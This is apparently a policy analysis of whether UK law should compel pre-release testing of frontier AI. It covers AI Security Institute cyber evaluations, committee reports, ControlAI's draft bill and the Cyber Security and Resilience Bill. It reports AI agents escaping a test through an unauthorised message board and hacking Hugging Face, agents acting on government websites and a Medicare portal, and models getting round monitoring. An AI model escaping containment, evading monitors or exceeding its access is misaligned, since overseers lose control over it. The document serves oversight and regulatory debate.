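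### Scores that move, and no pass mark

Test results also depend on how much computing power the tester uses. The Institute let models process up to 100 million tokens (word fragments) on each attempt at a cyber range, and the strongest models were still improving when they reached that limit. Results are noisy when testers make only a few attempts. OpenAI's system card reports that GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, while in May the Institute reported three of ten. A difference of two attempts means little, but it could easily decide whether a model crosses a legal threshold.

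Models also change after the tests. The Institute later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six out of ten attempts, compared with three for the earlier version. In three attempts, it also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had never finished. The Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that "notable capability jumps do not always require new model releases". Customers can also make a released model more capable by building better software around it.

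Even a precise and lasting score would not settle what to do about it, because no law or agreed standard sets how well a model must do at hacking before its developer should hold it back. The Institute began work on such thresholds in 2024, but developers still largely set their own. OpenAI, for example, rated GPT-5.5's cyber capability "High" rather than "Critical" under its own framework. According to Raconteur, OpenAI and Anthropic have also complained that the British and American institutes use different tests. The complaint is fair, although a common test would be easier for companies to train their models to pass.

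### Does testing the model alone give false assurance?

*Safety first?* (2024), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, made a more basic criticism. It argued that safety depends not just on the model but on the product built around it, the people who use it and the setting. A drug regulator knows roughly who will take a medicine and why, but someone testing GPT-4 could not know what thousands of companies would build with it. The institute also warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which the government tests one version and the public gets another. Its fuller study, *Under the radar?* (2024), drew on interviews and a literature review. According to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, the study's main conclusion was that evaluations are useful but not enough on their own.

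The AI Security Institute largely agrees, and does not offer its tests as proof that a model is safe. It defends them as serving a narrower purpose, which the AI minister described to Computer Weekly as finding vulnerabilities and fixing them "before they are widely used".

The Ada Lovelace Institute is plainly right about many harms. Testing a model on a cyber range can't show whether a chatbot will give bad advice to a benefits claimant. Its argument is much weaker for the dangers that the AI Security Institute focuses on. If a model can find and exploit software flaws, every product built on it will have that ability in some form, and attackers will look for the product with the weakest safeguards. The Ada Lovelace Institute also wrote that evaluations are "meaningless" without the power to block a release. The GPT-5 fixes are evidence against that, since OpenAI made them when no British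 official could have stopped the launch.

False assurance remains a risk, mostly because of how people use the results. A company could advertise that the government had tested its model, and a minister could be tempted to say the same after something went wrong. A legal duty would make this worse if the public mistook a compulsory test for official approval.

### What a law would have to specify

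If Parliament required developers to "provide access" to their frontier models without specifying what kind of access or when, a company could comply by sending the Institute a login for the public version on the morning of the launch.

For testing to be informative, the duty would have to cover the version customers will get and one with reduced safeguards, along with any reasoning the model writes and the developer's own test results. It should let the Institute ask for fine-tuning when early results justify it. The developer's engineers would also have to be available, because a misconfigured model can waste much of a short testing period.

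The law would also have to set a minimum time for testing. Automated tests and the specialist work that follows take two to four weeks in total, after which the developer needs time to fix any problems and the Institute needs time to check the fixes. The Institute has suggested doing most of the testing on an earlier, similar version if three weeks would delay a launch too long, but nobody has settled how similar that version must be.

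The results of a single test at launch would soon go out of date, so developers would have to report significant later changes and let the Institute test again. A duty that applied only on public release would miss models that a company uses internally for months, unless it required the company to disclose that use. Parliament would also have to require the Institute at least to protect the models it receives and to contain what they do during the tests.

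Most of these details would soon be out of date if an Act listed them. For example, hardly anyone drafting a bill in 2023 would have thought to include access to a model's written reasoning. An Act could instead require whatever access is reasonably necessary to assess specified risks, and leave the technical list to rules that ministers can update.

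## Who wants a change in the law, and what exactly do they propose?

In 2026 two parliamentary committees, more than 70 individual MPs and peers, and a campaign group with its own draft bill all called for binding law on advanced AI, but they want quite different things. One committee wants the state to have a legal right to examine frontier models. The other worries more about uses such as facial recognition, and the campaigners would make it a crime to build superintelligence. The government once planned its own law, but now argues that a legal duty to test models would backfire.

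### From a promised bill to a refusal

Labour won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. Later that year Peter Kyle, then science secretary, planned to make the companies' voluntary commitments legally binding and to turn the Institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers would fund but not run from day to day. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, cites Kyle's pledge on the commitments in a briefing on AI regulation. But the commitments, made in Seoul, are so loose about outside testing that making them binding might not have guaranteed the Institute access to any model.

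No such bill followed. Ministers gave noncommittal answers in March and July 2025, and by 2026 they had a standard reply. In a written answer of 23 February, carried in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Kanishka Narayan favoured regulation at the point of use for "the vast majority" of AI systems, and said that the government would act where evidence showed that more was needed. In April an MP or peer asked about requiring independent safety assessments before anyone develops AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan's reply, also in Parallel Parliament, began with the same sentence and described the Institute's job as gathering evidence for the government. On 20 May an MP asked whether voluntary commitments were enough. In Westminster Brief's record, the minister pointed to existing rules at the point of use and to new powers over chatbots.

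Regulating at the point of use means that, for example, a medical regulator oversees AI in hospitals and a financial regulator oversees AI in banks. This works reasonably well when the danger comes from the setting, but badly for a model that can break into computer networks, because the person using it may be a criminal whom no regulator oversees. The words "vast majority" leave room for exceptions, and frontier models are the obvious candidates. In August, Narayan defended voluntary testing but did not rule out legislation.

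In September, the Labour MP Alex Sobel presented a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the Prime Minister to support it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government said a ban was not the right approach. But it was "exploring" narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). In October, it proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

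On 30 November Andy Burnham gave MPs four principles for AI, which he hopes to turn into an international agreement when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The principles were that people should stay in control of AI, that developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts should check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the laboratories, and that AI should serve good purposes. Burnham said that some people in the industry had told him "intervention is needed". None of the principles, as he set them out, was a proposal for a British law.

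Pressure for a law kept growing that week. Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, called for testing before release to become the norm, which would not necessarily require a law. On 4 December the chair of the Commons technology committee asked for urgent regulation after warnings that AI could threaten internet encryption, according to Politics Home's *Urgent Regulation Needed Over AI Threat To Encryption, Says Tech Committee Chair* (2026).

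Two days later Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected the idea. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reports him saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks disappear. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he specifically opposed legally requiring independent testing before release. He mainly worried that Britain would pass a law and find it had "lost access to the frontier models". Officials reportedly also fear that the Institute could lose its early access to American models if a regulator is created. Byrne answered that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

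Burnham wants independent checks, and Reynolds doesn't want a British law to require them. The two positions are compatible if an international agreement comes first. But a treaty doesn't normally bind private companies in Britain until Parliament passes a law to implement it, so an international agreement would probably lead to an Act anyway. Reynolds's argument is therefore much stronger against Britain acting alone than against any legislation at all.

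### The business committee's ten gaps

The most direct parliamentary challenge to the voluntary system is the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. Byrne's committee has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members. Its inquiry opened on 13 October with former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. According to the committee's announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the MPs then questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, followed by the Institute and senior officials. They agreed their report, the first in a series, four weeks later.

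The committee calls the Institute's work "invaluable", but says voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that the Institute will get new models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when public and company safety assessments differ. Most of the public debate since September has been about access before release. But compelled access alone wouldn't settle a disagreement over safety, because the developer's view would still prevail.

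The report identifies ten gaps in British law and policy, and makes recommendations on each. Five of them mostly concern the period before release:

- Nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
- The state has no statutory power to get access to models.
- Nobody independently verifies companies' claims about safety.
- There are too few controls on training, on internal deployment and on keeping a model contained.
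- Developers don't have to produce evidence of safety before release.

The other gaps are no mandatory incident reporting, no power to restrict or halt deployment, weak safeguards for irreversible releases, poor arrangements for liability and redress, and too little protection for whistleblowers. Open-weight models are the clearest example of an irreversible release.

It was sensible to separate a power of access from a duty to produce evidence. With a power of access, the state has to find the problem. If developers must produce evidence before release, they have to make the case that their model is acceptable, and they, rather than the testers, bear the consequences of a late or incomplete submission. The committee calls what is missing "safety-proof evidence", an unfortunate phrase because no test can prove that a frontier model is safe. A workable duty would require evidence that specified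 risks are below a specified level.

That makes the first gap the most important, since neither a demand for evidence nor a power to stop a release is much use until someone has decided how much risk is too much. The committee says the government must make these decisions, accountable to Parliament and informed by research institutions. This seems right, because the Institute can estimate how much a model would help someone trying to make a virus, but how much help the public should tolerate is a political judgement.

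Verification matters partly because companies can limit what outsiders publish. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Some redactions may be justified, because a detailed account of a monitoring system could help someone evade it. But if the company alone decides what to remove, readers can't tell whether a redaction protects security or the company's reputation.

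The committee also thinks Britain may need five approaches at once: targeted legislation for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm would be a bigger change than a testing duty. Health and safety law similarly makes employers responsible for protecting people without listing every precaution. Such a duty would be less likely to go out of date than a list of tests. But unless the state also had access to models, it might not learn that a developer had breached the duty until after the harm had happened.

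Early in the report, the committee admits that most of the strongest models come from American and Chinese companies, which it describes as "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". If that were completely true, statutory access would be of very little use for the models that matter most.

### A regulator for AI in general

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) came out on 14 September, six days after Sobel was due to present his bill. The committee of MPs and peers, which Sobel also chairs, held ten evidence sessions and received more than 70 written submissions. Its report concentrates on different problems from his bill, namely discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get a remedy. Its examples include sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners, software that flags workers for discipline without good reason, and facial recognition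 in public places.

Parliament's human rights committee wants a dedicated AI Bill, a new regulator, a ban on the most dangerous uses, and risk-based rules for other uses, with strong sanctions. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) describes the proposed regulator as having "teeth" and covering the whole AI supply chain. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026) counts 20 recommendations, including due diligence duties on developers and a ban on software that infers people's emotions.

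The committee's best argument is that large developers can use contracts to pass liability to the businesses and public bodies that deploy their systems, even though deployers often have fewer resources and know less about the model. A council can't retrain a model that discriminates against some of its residents, but the developer might be able to. This is a good reason to put duties on developers rather than regulating only at the point of use. It is a weaker reason to give the Institute the right to run hacking tests before a launch, since those tests wouldn't find most of the harms in the report.

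Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, has a similar aim. His AI (Regulation) Bill, first introduced in 2023, would create a statutory AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators, look for gaps between them and monitor risks across the whole system. *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (Holmes, 2026) cites research by the Ada Lovelace Institute in which 89% of the public supported an independent regulator. That support doesn't settle whether the regulator should inspect unreleased frontier models or mainly help existing regulators work together.

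### ControlAI's bill

ControlAI has made two proposals for who should hold these powers. In its earlier briefing, written before the government broke up DSIT, it wanted the Institute to become an independent regulator that could enforce safety standards for frontier models. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which has the same title as Sobel's, gives the powers to the Home Secretary instead. The Home Secretary could delegate enforcement to a public authority and appoint outsiders, presumably including the Institute's staff, to test models.

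The draft defines superintelligence by what it could do to the state. A system qualifies if it could seriously damage national security because it is able to neutralise, displace or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. No existing model clearly meets that test, so most of the bill deals with what ControlAI calls precursors:

- **Resources** are the inputs needed to build such a system, starting with computing power. Designated suppliers would have to record who used their computing power, how much, and for what purpose if they knew it.
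- **Skills** are abilities that suggest a system is getting close. The bill names hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, in each case without meaningful human direction.
- **Accelerants** are research goals that would bring superintelligence closer. The first on the list is AI that carries out much of AI research itself.

Anyone who intentionally or recklessly worked towards superintelligence could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. The same penalties would apply to intentional work on automated AI research, which leading laboratories already conduct.

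The access power is unusually strong. Inspectors could enter business premises, demand records and require access to "any AI system", including its tools and technical functions. They could test the system themselves and require the company's staff to help. They could also forbid the company to watch the test or keep a copy of the test's design, which would deal with the Institute's fear that developers will train later models on the test questions. Anyone who refused without a reasonable excuse could get up to two years in prison.

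But the bill wouldn't set up routine testing before each launch. An inspection could take place only if the company already had certain duties under the Act or the Home Secretary had reasonable grounds to suspect one of the main offences. Inspectors wouldn't have to wait for a launch, so they could examine a model that a company was using only internally. The disadvantage is that a developer could release a new model untested if nobody had ordered an inspection.

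The Home Secretary could stop work in two ways. To issue a suspension notice, the Home Secretary would have to reasonably believe that someone had broken the law or was likely to, and that continuing the work would create a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. An emergency direction wouldn't require any breach, and could order a company to stop using a system whose precursor skills had reached, or were approaching, a level that threatened national security. Each direction could last up to six months, and the Home Secretary would have to give Parliament reasons for renewing it. Some peers have separately proposed emergency shutdown powers. These could be valuable in a crisis, but a minister would need good information about the model to know when to use them.

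Parts of the draft look hard to defend. Intentional work designed to produce a "material improvement" in a system's independent hacking ability would count as working towards superintelligence, even if the purpose was to strengthen cyber defences. Read literally, this might also cover some of the Institute's own work, because its testers sometimes fine-tune models to look for dangerous abilities. The prohibitions bind the Crown, and the bill expressly rules out the defence that the work was an adjunct to other research. A court might read the offence more narrowly, but Parliament shouldn't make government testers rely on that. The draft also contains simpler mistakes, such as a penalty for ignoring the required precautions that refers to section 13(7) when the offence is in section 13(9).

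The offences would apply only to activities that took place at least substantially in the United Kingdom. The bill would therefore most affect Google DeepMind in London and other developers working in Britain. It might not cover a model that an American company trained and tested entirely in the United States, as Anthropic may have done with Mythos 5.1. Figueiredo judged Sobel's bill unlikely to become law.

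The main proposals differ most in who would hold the power and what would trigger it:

| Proposal | Who would hold the power | What developers would have to provide | Trigger | Could the state stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | Government, accountable to Parliament, would decide acceptable risk | Access to models and evidence of safety before release | Frontier AI, with risk thresholds to be defined | The committee wants to fill this gap |
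| Joint Committee on Human Rights | A new AI regulator | Due diligence on risks to people's rights | How risky the AI is | It would ban the most dangerous uses |
| ControlAI, earlier briefing | The Institute, as an independent regulator | Compliance with safety standards | Frontier models | Possibly, by enforcing the standards |
| ControlAI, draft bill | The Home Secretary, who could delegate | Any AI system, for testing in private | Duties under the Act, or suspicion of an offence | Yes, for activities in the UK |

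### Would testing have caught the 2026 incidents?

Supporters of legislation often point to incidents in 2026 involving AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. The business committee says that agents "have broken out of test environments, accessed government systems, and bypassed safeguards". Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, described one case in a letter to Narayan titled *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). In July several OpenAI agents got past the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorised message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. Onwurah asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough and whether the government was considering statutory requirements.

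This was a serious failure, but it is weak evidence for compulsory testing before release. The agents escaped during a test, so more testing would not in itself have contained them. It might have given a warning that models were inclined to behave this way, but the Institute already had such a warning that month from its study of cheating, and its own agents still went on to act against real targets. Better containment and someone watching the runs as they happened would have helped.

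The committee's reference to government systems probably covers incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October. Its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. Here too, a test just before public launch could have come too late. These cases support the committee's proposals on containment, internal deployment and incident reporting much more strongly than they support a duty to submit finished models. With a reporting duty, other laboratories and the Institute would at least have learned what to guard against.

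Attacks by people using AI are a different problem. Burnham told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also reports evidence that AI had helped someone attack the Department for Work and Pensions. Testing before release could prevent some such attacks by exposing weak safeguards, but it would help much less if the attackers used an open-weight model, since they could remove the safeguards themselves.

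The Institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, are also worried about what happens inside the companies. In a letter to Burnham on 29 November, they warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that this appeared to be speeding up development. In another passage that Burnham read to MPs, they said that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, but stressed that they were highly uncertain. They don't ask for legal powers in either passage, which is unsurprising when officials are writing to a Prime Minister whose government hasn't proposed a testing duty. But if they are right, some of the most important risks will appear while a company is still using a model to develop its successor, well before any public release.

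## What powers would the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill create?

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the closest the government has come to legislating for compelled access, although most of it has little to do with AI. Its main purpose is to protect essential services, such as hospitals, power and drinking water, from cyberattacks and computer failures. On 19 October 2026 the government tabled a new clause on AI, which critics say would let ministers inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. They may be roughly right about how far the power could extend. But the clause leaves important decisions to later regulations, and it would reach developers through the essential services that use their models. That makes it a poor substitute for a duty to let the Institute test frontier models before release.

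The Bill was in the House of Lords when ministers tabled the AI clause. According to UK Parliament's official record, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), the government introduced the Bill in November 2025 and the Commons passed it on 16 June 2026. Peers debated it in committee in early September. The clause came at the next stage, report, which is normally the last chance for peers to make large changes. The report debate was due on Monday 26 October, and going into it, neither House had agreed to the clause. Anything the Lords add also needs the Commons' approval, because both Houses must pass the same text.

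Even an enacted clause would probably do little at first, so AI developers should not expect new testing duties on the day the Bill becomes law. Many of the Bill's main reforms need secondary legislation (regulations that ministers make under an Act), according to *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, a guide by the law firm Travers Smith. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the AI measures will also depend on later regulations, with industry consultation.

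### How an AI developer could be caught

The Bill updates 2018 regulations that require operators of essential services to manage the risks to their computer systems and report serious incidents. It extends the regulations to several more kinds of business. In Westminster Brief's record of the Lords second reading, the minister named data centres, companies that control large electrical loads remotely, and managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT.

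AI developers are not a category on that list. A developer with a large data centre in Britain could come under the Bill, but its duties would concern the security of the data centre, not what its models can do. The existing regulations also cover "relevant digital services", such as cloud computing and search engines. By late August, UK Parliament's list of proposed amendments included one meant to establish whether generative AI models and agents fell into that category, so at least one peer evidently thought this was unclear.

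AI developers are more likely to come under the Bill as critical suppliers. As introduced, the Bill lets a regulator designate a company that supplies goods or services directly to an essential service and relies on computer systems to do so. The regulator must also believe that an incident affecting those systems could disrupt the service, and that the disruption would probably have a significant effect on the economy or daily life. Small companies can qualify. In Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate* (2026), Kanishka Narayan explained that the Bill uses size as an imperfect proxy for risk and relies on the supplier provisions to cover important smaller providers.

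The word "directly" could make a big difference for AI, because many organisations get a model through a cloud company or as part of another company's software. Lord Arbuthnot and Lord Clement-Jones proposed extending the test to suppliers who work "through one or more intermediaries", if the essential service materially depends on them. They explained in a UK Parliament amendment paper that regulators should be able to look beyond immediate contractual suppliers. Without such a change, a regulator would have a much easier case against a developer that sells its model directly to a power company than against one whose model is part of another firm's product.

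Designation alone would require little of a developer. Written evidence published by the UK Parliament objected that critical suppliers could be designated "without corresponding baseline duties". Ministers would have to set those duties in regulations.

### What the regulations could require

The fullest public account of what the AI regulations could contain comes from a critic. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their platforms and make developers test their own models. These powers are quite different, because a developer that only had to run its own tests could submit a report much like those companies already write.

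A week before tabling the clause, Narayan said the government wanted operators to identify and report near misses, organisations to reduce the risks that AI creates, and somebody to review serious incidents so that others could learn from them. A near miss might be an AI agent trying to turn off an alarm at a water treatment works and failing because an engineer notices.

Under the Bill as introduced, a regulated organisation must give first notice of a serious incident within 24 hours and a full report within 72. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reports that the government has since widened the information organisations must consider when deciding whether to report. But these deadlines help little if nobody notices the incident. In *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026), Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks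 gives the example of an OpenAI agent getting into Australia's Medicare portal, an incident that took months to come to light. She argues that a reporting duty needs to come with proper monitoring of agents as they run. This seems right, and the duty to monitor would fall at least partly on the hospital or power company using the agent.

Smith warns that "politicians" could punish companies that don't comply. Elsewhere in the Bill, punishing companies is mostly the job of each sector's regulator, such as Ofgem in energy, although in some sectors the regulator is formally a minister. The Bill as introduced sets a maximum fine of £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, for serious breaches, and £10 million or 2% for lesser ones. If the AI regulations used the same scale, a developer with an annual worldwide turnover of £10 billion could be fined up to £400 million.

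Ministers have also looked at measures aimed at the customer. *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in August they floated a ban on essential services buying from risky vendors. Howse writes that by early September they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. Such powers could keep a dangerous model out of a power station, and they would be easier to enforce because the power station is in Britain. But somebody would first have to find out that the model was dangerous, and neither measure alone would help with that.

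### Is it a power over AI companies anywhere in the world?

Smith and the government describe the powers very differently. Smith writes of powers to regulate AI companies "located anywhere in the world". According to Telecompaper's summary, the government wants to understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) likewise presents the plan as protection for hospitals and utilities, including against AI systems that escape human oversight.

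The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the government is describing what it wants to do, while Smith is describing what it would be allowed to do. Suppose an AI agent at a water company opens the wrong valve. The company has records of what the agent did, but the developer may be the only one who can explain why, and investigators might need to rerun the same version of the model under the same conditions. A serious power to investigate AI incidents would therefore have to include some power to inspect developers and test their models, even if the government's purpose is modest.

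The supplier route is narrower than "anywhere in the world" suggests, because the phrase only describes where a supplier can be based. A developer in California or Beijing could be a critical supplier, but only if a British essential service depended on its model. Having a customer in the energy industry wouldn't be enough if that customer only used the model to draft emails, since losing the model would hardly disrupt the power supply.

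Smith also says that a developer could come into scope if an energy company or data centre used something built on its open-weight model. The ordinary supplier conditions fit that case badly because they concern the effects of a failure in the supplier's own systems. Once a company has downloaded a model and runs it on its own machines, the model keeps working if the developer's systems fail. The developer may not know that the company is using the model. To impose duties on that developer, ministers would need something broader than the supplier test in the Bill as introduced.

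The most alarming reading, that the government planned to use the clause to impose a general testing duty, also fits poorly with what ministers said later. In December, about seven weeks after the government tabled the clause, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, was still arguing against a legal requirement for independent testing before release. But a power to make regulations can remain in law long after the ministers who asked for it leave office, and a later government might use it more boldly.

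### The same model with two kinds of customer

A company that runs part of the electricity network could buy access to a new model directly from its American developer and use the model to detect faults and reroute power. After a few months, the company's engineers might no longer be able to run the network properly without it.

At that point the energy regulator could consider designating the developer as a critical supplier. The regulator would look at whether a failure in the developer's systems could interrupt the electricity supply, and how many people that would affect. If it designated the developer, and if ministers had made the necessary regulations, the developer might have to report incidents, answer investigators' questions, and test the model or let officials test it. The developer could be fined for refusing.

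If the only customers were ten million people using the model at home to plan holidays and write cover letters, no essential service would depend on the model. The supplier route therefore wouldn't apply, and the developer would have none of these duties.

Neither version of the story includes a compulsory test before release. In the first, the regulator can act only once an electricity network depends on the model, which isn't yet true of a newly launched one. The most plausible exception is a developer that a regulator had already designated because of an older model. Regulations might then require the developer to test a new model before moving the electricity company over to it, but it could already have released that model to everybody else. In his October announcement Narayan told developers "do not release the system" if they could not adequately control the risks, but the supplier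 route doesn't make that advice a legal duty.

A more basic problem is that the supplier route would depend on whether an essential service relies on a model, rather than on what the model can do. The consumer model might be extremely good at hacking, and one of those ten million people might use it to attack the electricity network. The network company would have a duty to defend itself, but the supplier route would not require the developer to find out beforehand how much its model could help an attacker. The route would also exclude a model that the developer used only internally, however capable it was.

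### Would the Institute gain anything?

The government's October announcements gave the Institute the job of helping the National Cyber Security Centre and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport plan for incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm. They gave it no powers of its own, and its access to unreleased models remained voluntary.

Some peers wanted the Bill to go further. An amendment from Baroness Kidron, published by UK Parliament, would have given the Institute a statutory role in deciding who the regime covers. This would have brought the Institute's technical judgement into the law, but it would have fallen well short of a right to demand a model.

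The Institute might benefit indirectly from these powers. A regulator such as Ofgem presumably knows much less about getting past a frontier model's safeguards than about electricity, so it would probably ask the Institute for help when investigating an AI incident. The Institute could then test a model that the developer had been forced to provide, but the legal power would belong to the regulator and would arise only because something had gone wrong at an essential service.

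A developer in that position would want to know who else might see its information. Telecompaper reports that the government also proposed to restrict international information sharing under the Bill to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. American developers may find this more reassuring than having no limit.

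### A week to look at it

Smith's complaint about procedure is stronger than the one about geography. The Commons had finished with the Bill four months before the clause appeared. The Lords committee that checks whether ministers are taking too much power to make law by regulation had reported on 21 July, and the Lords Constitution Committee had reported three weeks before that. Peers had also finished their committee debates. On 12 October Narayan told Parliament that the government was still "considering" how to strengthen the regime. The government tabled the clause on 19 October, with debate due on Monday 26 October. Smith called that day "likely to be the only real chance" for scrutiny in either House. MPs do consider Lords amendments, but often in one short debate covering many of them.

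The subject had already come up in Parliament in February, when Ben Spencer, a Conservative shadow minister, moved an amendment requiring incident reports to include whether machine learning had produced a kind of failure not seen before in that sector, even if somebody had prevented the harm. The amendment (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026) resembles the government's later idea of reporting near misses. Ministers had also issued a press release about AI and the Bill a week earlier, so it isn't quite fair to say that they acted "quietly". But the press release was about reporting and learning from incidents, and didn't mention the powers Smith objects to, which are inspecting AI companies and making them test their models.

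Before Smith's article appeared, ministers had answered that they would consult. Narayan promised to consider proposals with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them out, and to keep Parliament informed as the Bill progressed. This would be in addition to the planned consultation with industry.

Consultation could improve the regulations a good deal. Baker says that the success of mandatory reporting will depend on which organisations it covers, what counts as "frontier" and how the law defines an "incident". People who run hospitals and power networks will have useful views on all three. But consultation isn't a substitute for debating the power itself, because Parliament can normally only accept or reject regulations, not amend them, and it very rarely rejects them. Some peers were already uneasy about how much the Bill left to ministers. UK Parliament's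 list for the September committee debates shows that Lord Clement-Jones proposed removing a power that would let a minister use regulations to change the consultation and scrutiny requirements for a code of practice. Ministers could address much of the complaint about the AI clause by publishing draft regulations before asking Parliament to approve the power to make them.

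## Would legal powers damage the cooperation that testing relies on?

Jonathan Reynolds warned that a British law could cut the country off from frontier models. Constantin also reports a separate fear among officials, that a regulator would end the Institute's early access. The officials think developers are open with the Institute because it can't hurt them, and would be less open if it could.

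### The case for a tester that cannot punish

An engineer at an AI company might discover, ten days before a launch, that the new model sometimes gets round the company's monitoring. Today the company can send the Institute a half-finished analysis, which may well be wrong, and get advice from people who have seen similar behaviour in other companies' models. If the Institute could fine the company, or help somebody block the launch, that analysis would become evidence. A sensible company would show it to its lawyers first. They would probably remove the speculation, which might be the most useful part, or advise waiting until the engineers were sure.

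A reluctant company could also obey the law and still make testing very slow, for instance by answering every question literally, in writing, on the last permitted day. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, assesses a proposed framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but let developers proceed if the agency missed a deadline. The think tank points out that the requirement would be binding only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to keep up. Under a rule like that, a developer that answered slowly would leave the agency less time to finish testing before the deadline.

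The Institute would be badly outmatched if its relationship with AI companies turned hostile. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports a speech in which Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, put worldwide spending on AI at more than £2 trillion a year and the Institute's funding at £80 million. She was arguing for more independent testing, but such a small institute has good reason to want the cooperation of the companies' engineers.

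Legal powers could also make it harder for the Institute to keep its staff. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says the Institute's work has depended on voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and that both need protecting. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the technical staff "its most critical asset" and note that the Institute recruited them despite paying less than the private sector. People who took a pay cut to do interesting research may not stay to draft enforcement notices and prepare for appeals. This is a guess, though, and ministers could test it by asking them. The committee clearly didn't think the risk ruled out legislation, since it listed the lack of statutory access among the ten gaps it identified.

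The most direct evidence that developers treat regulators differently concerns the EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act and has powers to demand information about general-purpose models and to evaluate them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that developers are reluctant to give the Office access "because it is a regulator".

Officials in London fear that legal powers would damage cooperation, but the evidence is thin. RUSI makes the point in one sentence and names no company. It was also writing soon after the American export restrictions of June 2026 and before the AI Office could use its powers in August. At that point the Office was known as a regulator but could not yet compel anyone, which is probably the worst position for getting access. Its experience up to then doesn't show how developers respond to a legal order.

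### What goodwill leaves out

Developers have their own reasons to want outside testing, and legal powers wouldn't remove all of them. A company that wants to know whether its model could help somebody make a nerve agent, for example, would still want to know if Parliament made testing compulsory. CEPA quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calling third-party testing "a really important part of the AI ecosystem". The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* says that CAISI earned its credibility with industry by consistently producing rigorous evaluations. CAISI's evaluations are voluntary too, though, so its record doesn't prove that companies would cooperate as willingly with a tester that had legal powers.

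A company's goodwill is much less dependable when it would rather not know what testers will find. Finding a weak safeguard six weeks before launch helps the company, but finding it two days before, when a competitor has just released its own model, may cost the company a great deal of money. The company knows this when it decides whether to share the model, and it can refuse. The failures of access so far, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mythos 5.1, happened when commercial or political pressure was high.

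The AI Security Institute's lack of enforcement powers also has a drawback. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when somebody identifies harm. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarises the group's complaint that the AI Security Institute is "disconnected from regulatory action". Developers may confide in the AI Security Institute for that reason. This works well when a company agrees with a finding and fixes the problem, but when the company disagrees, the AI Security Institute can keep quiet, or go public and put the relationship at risk.

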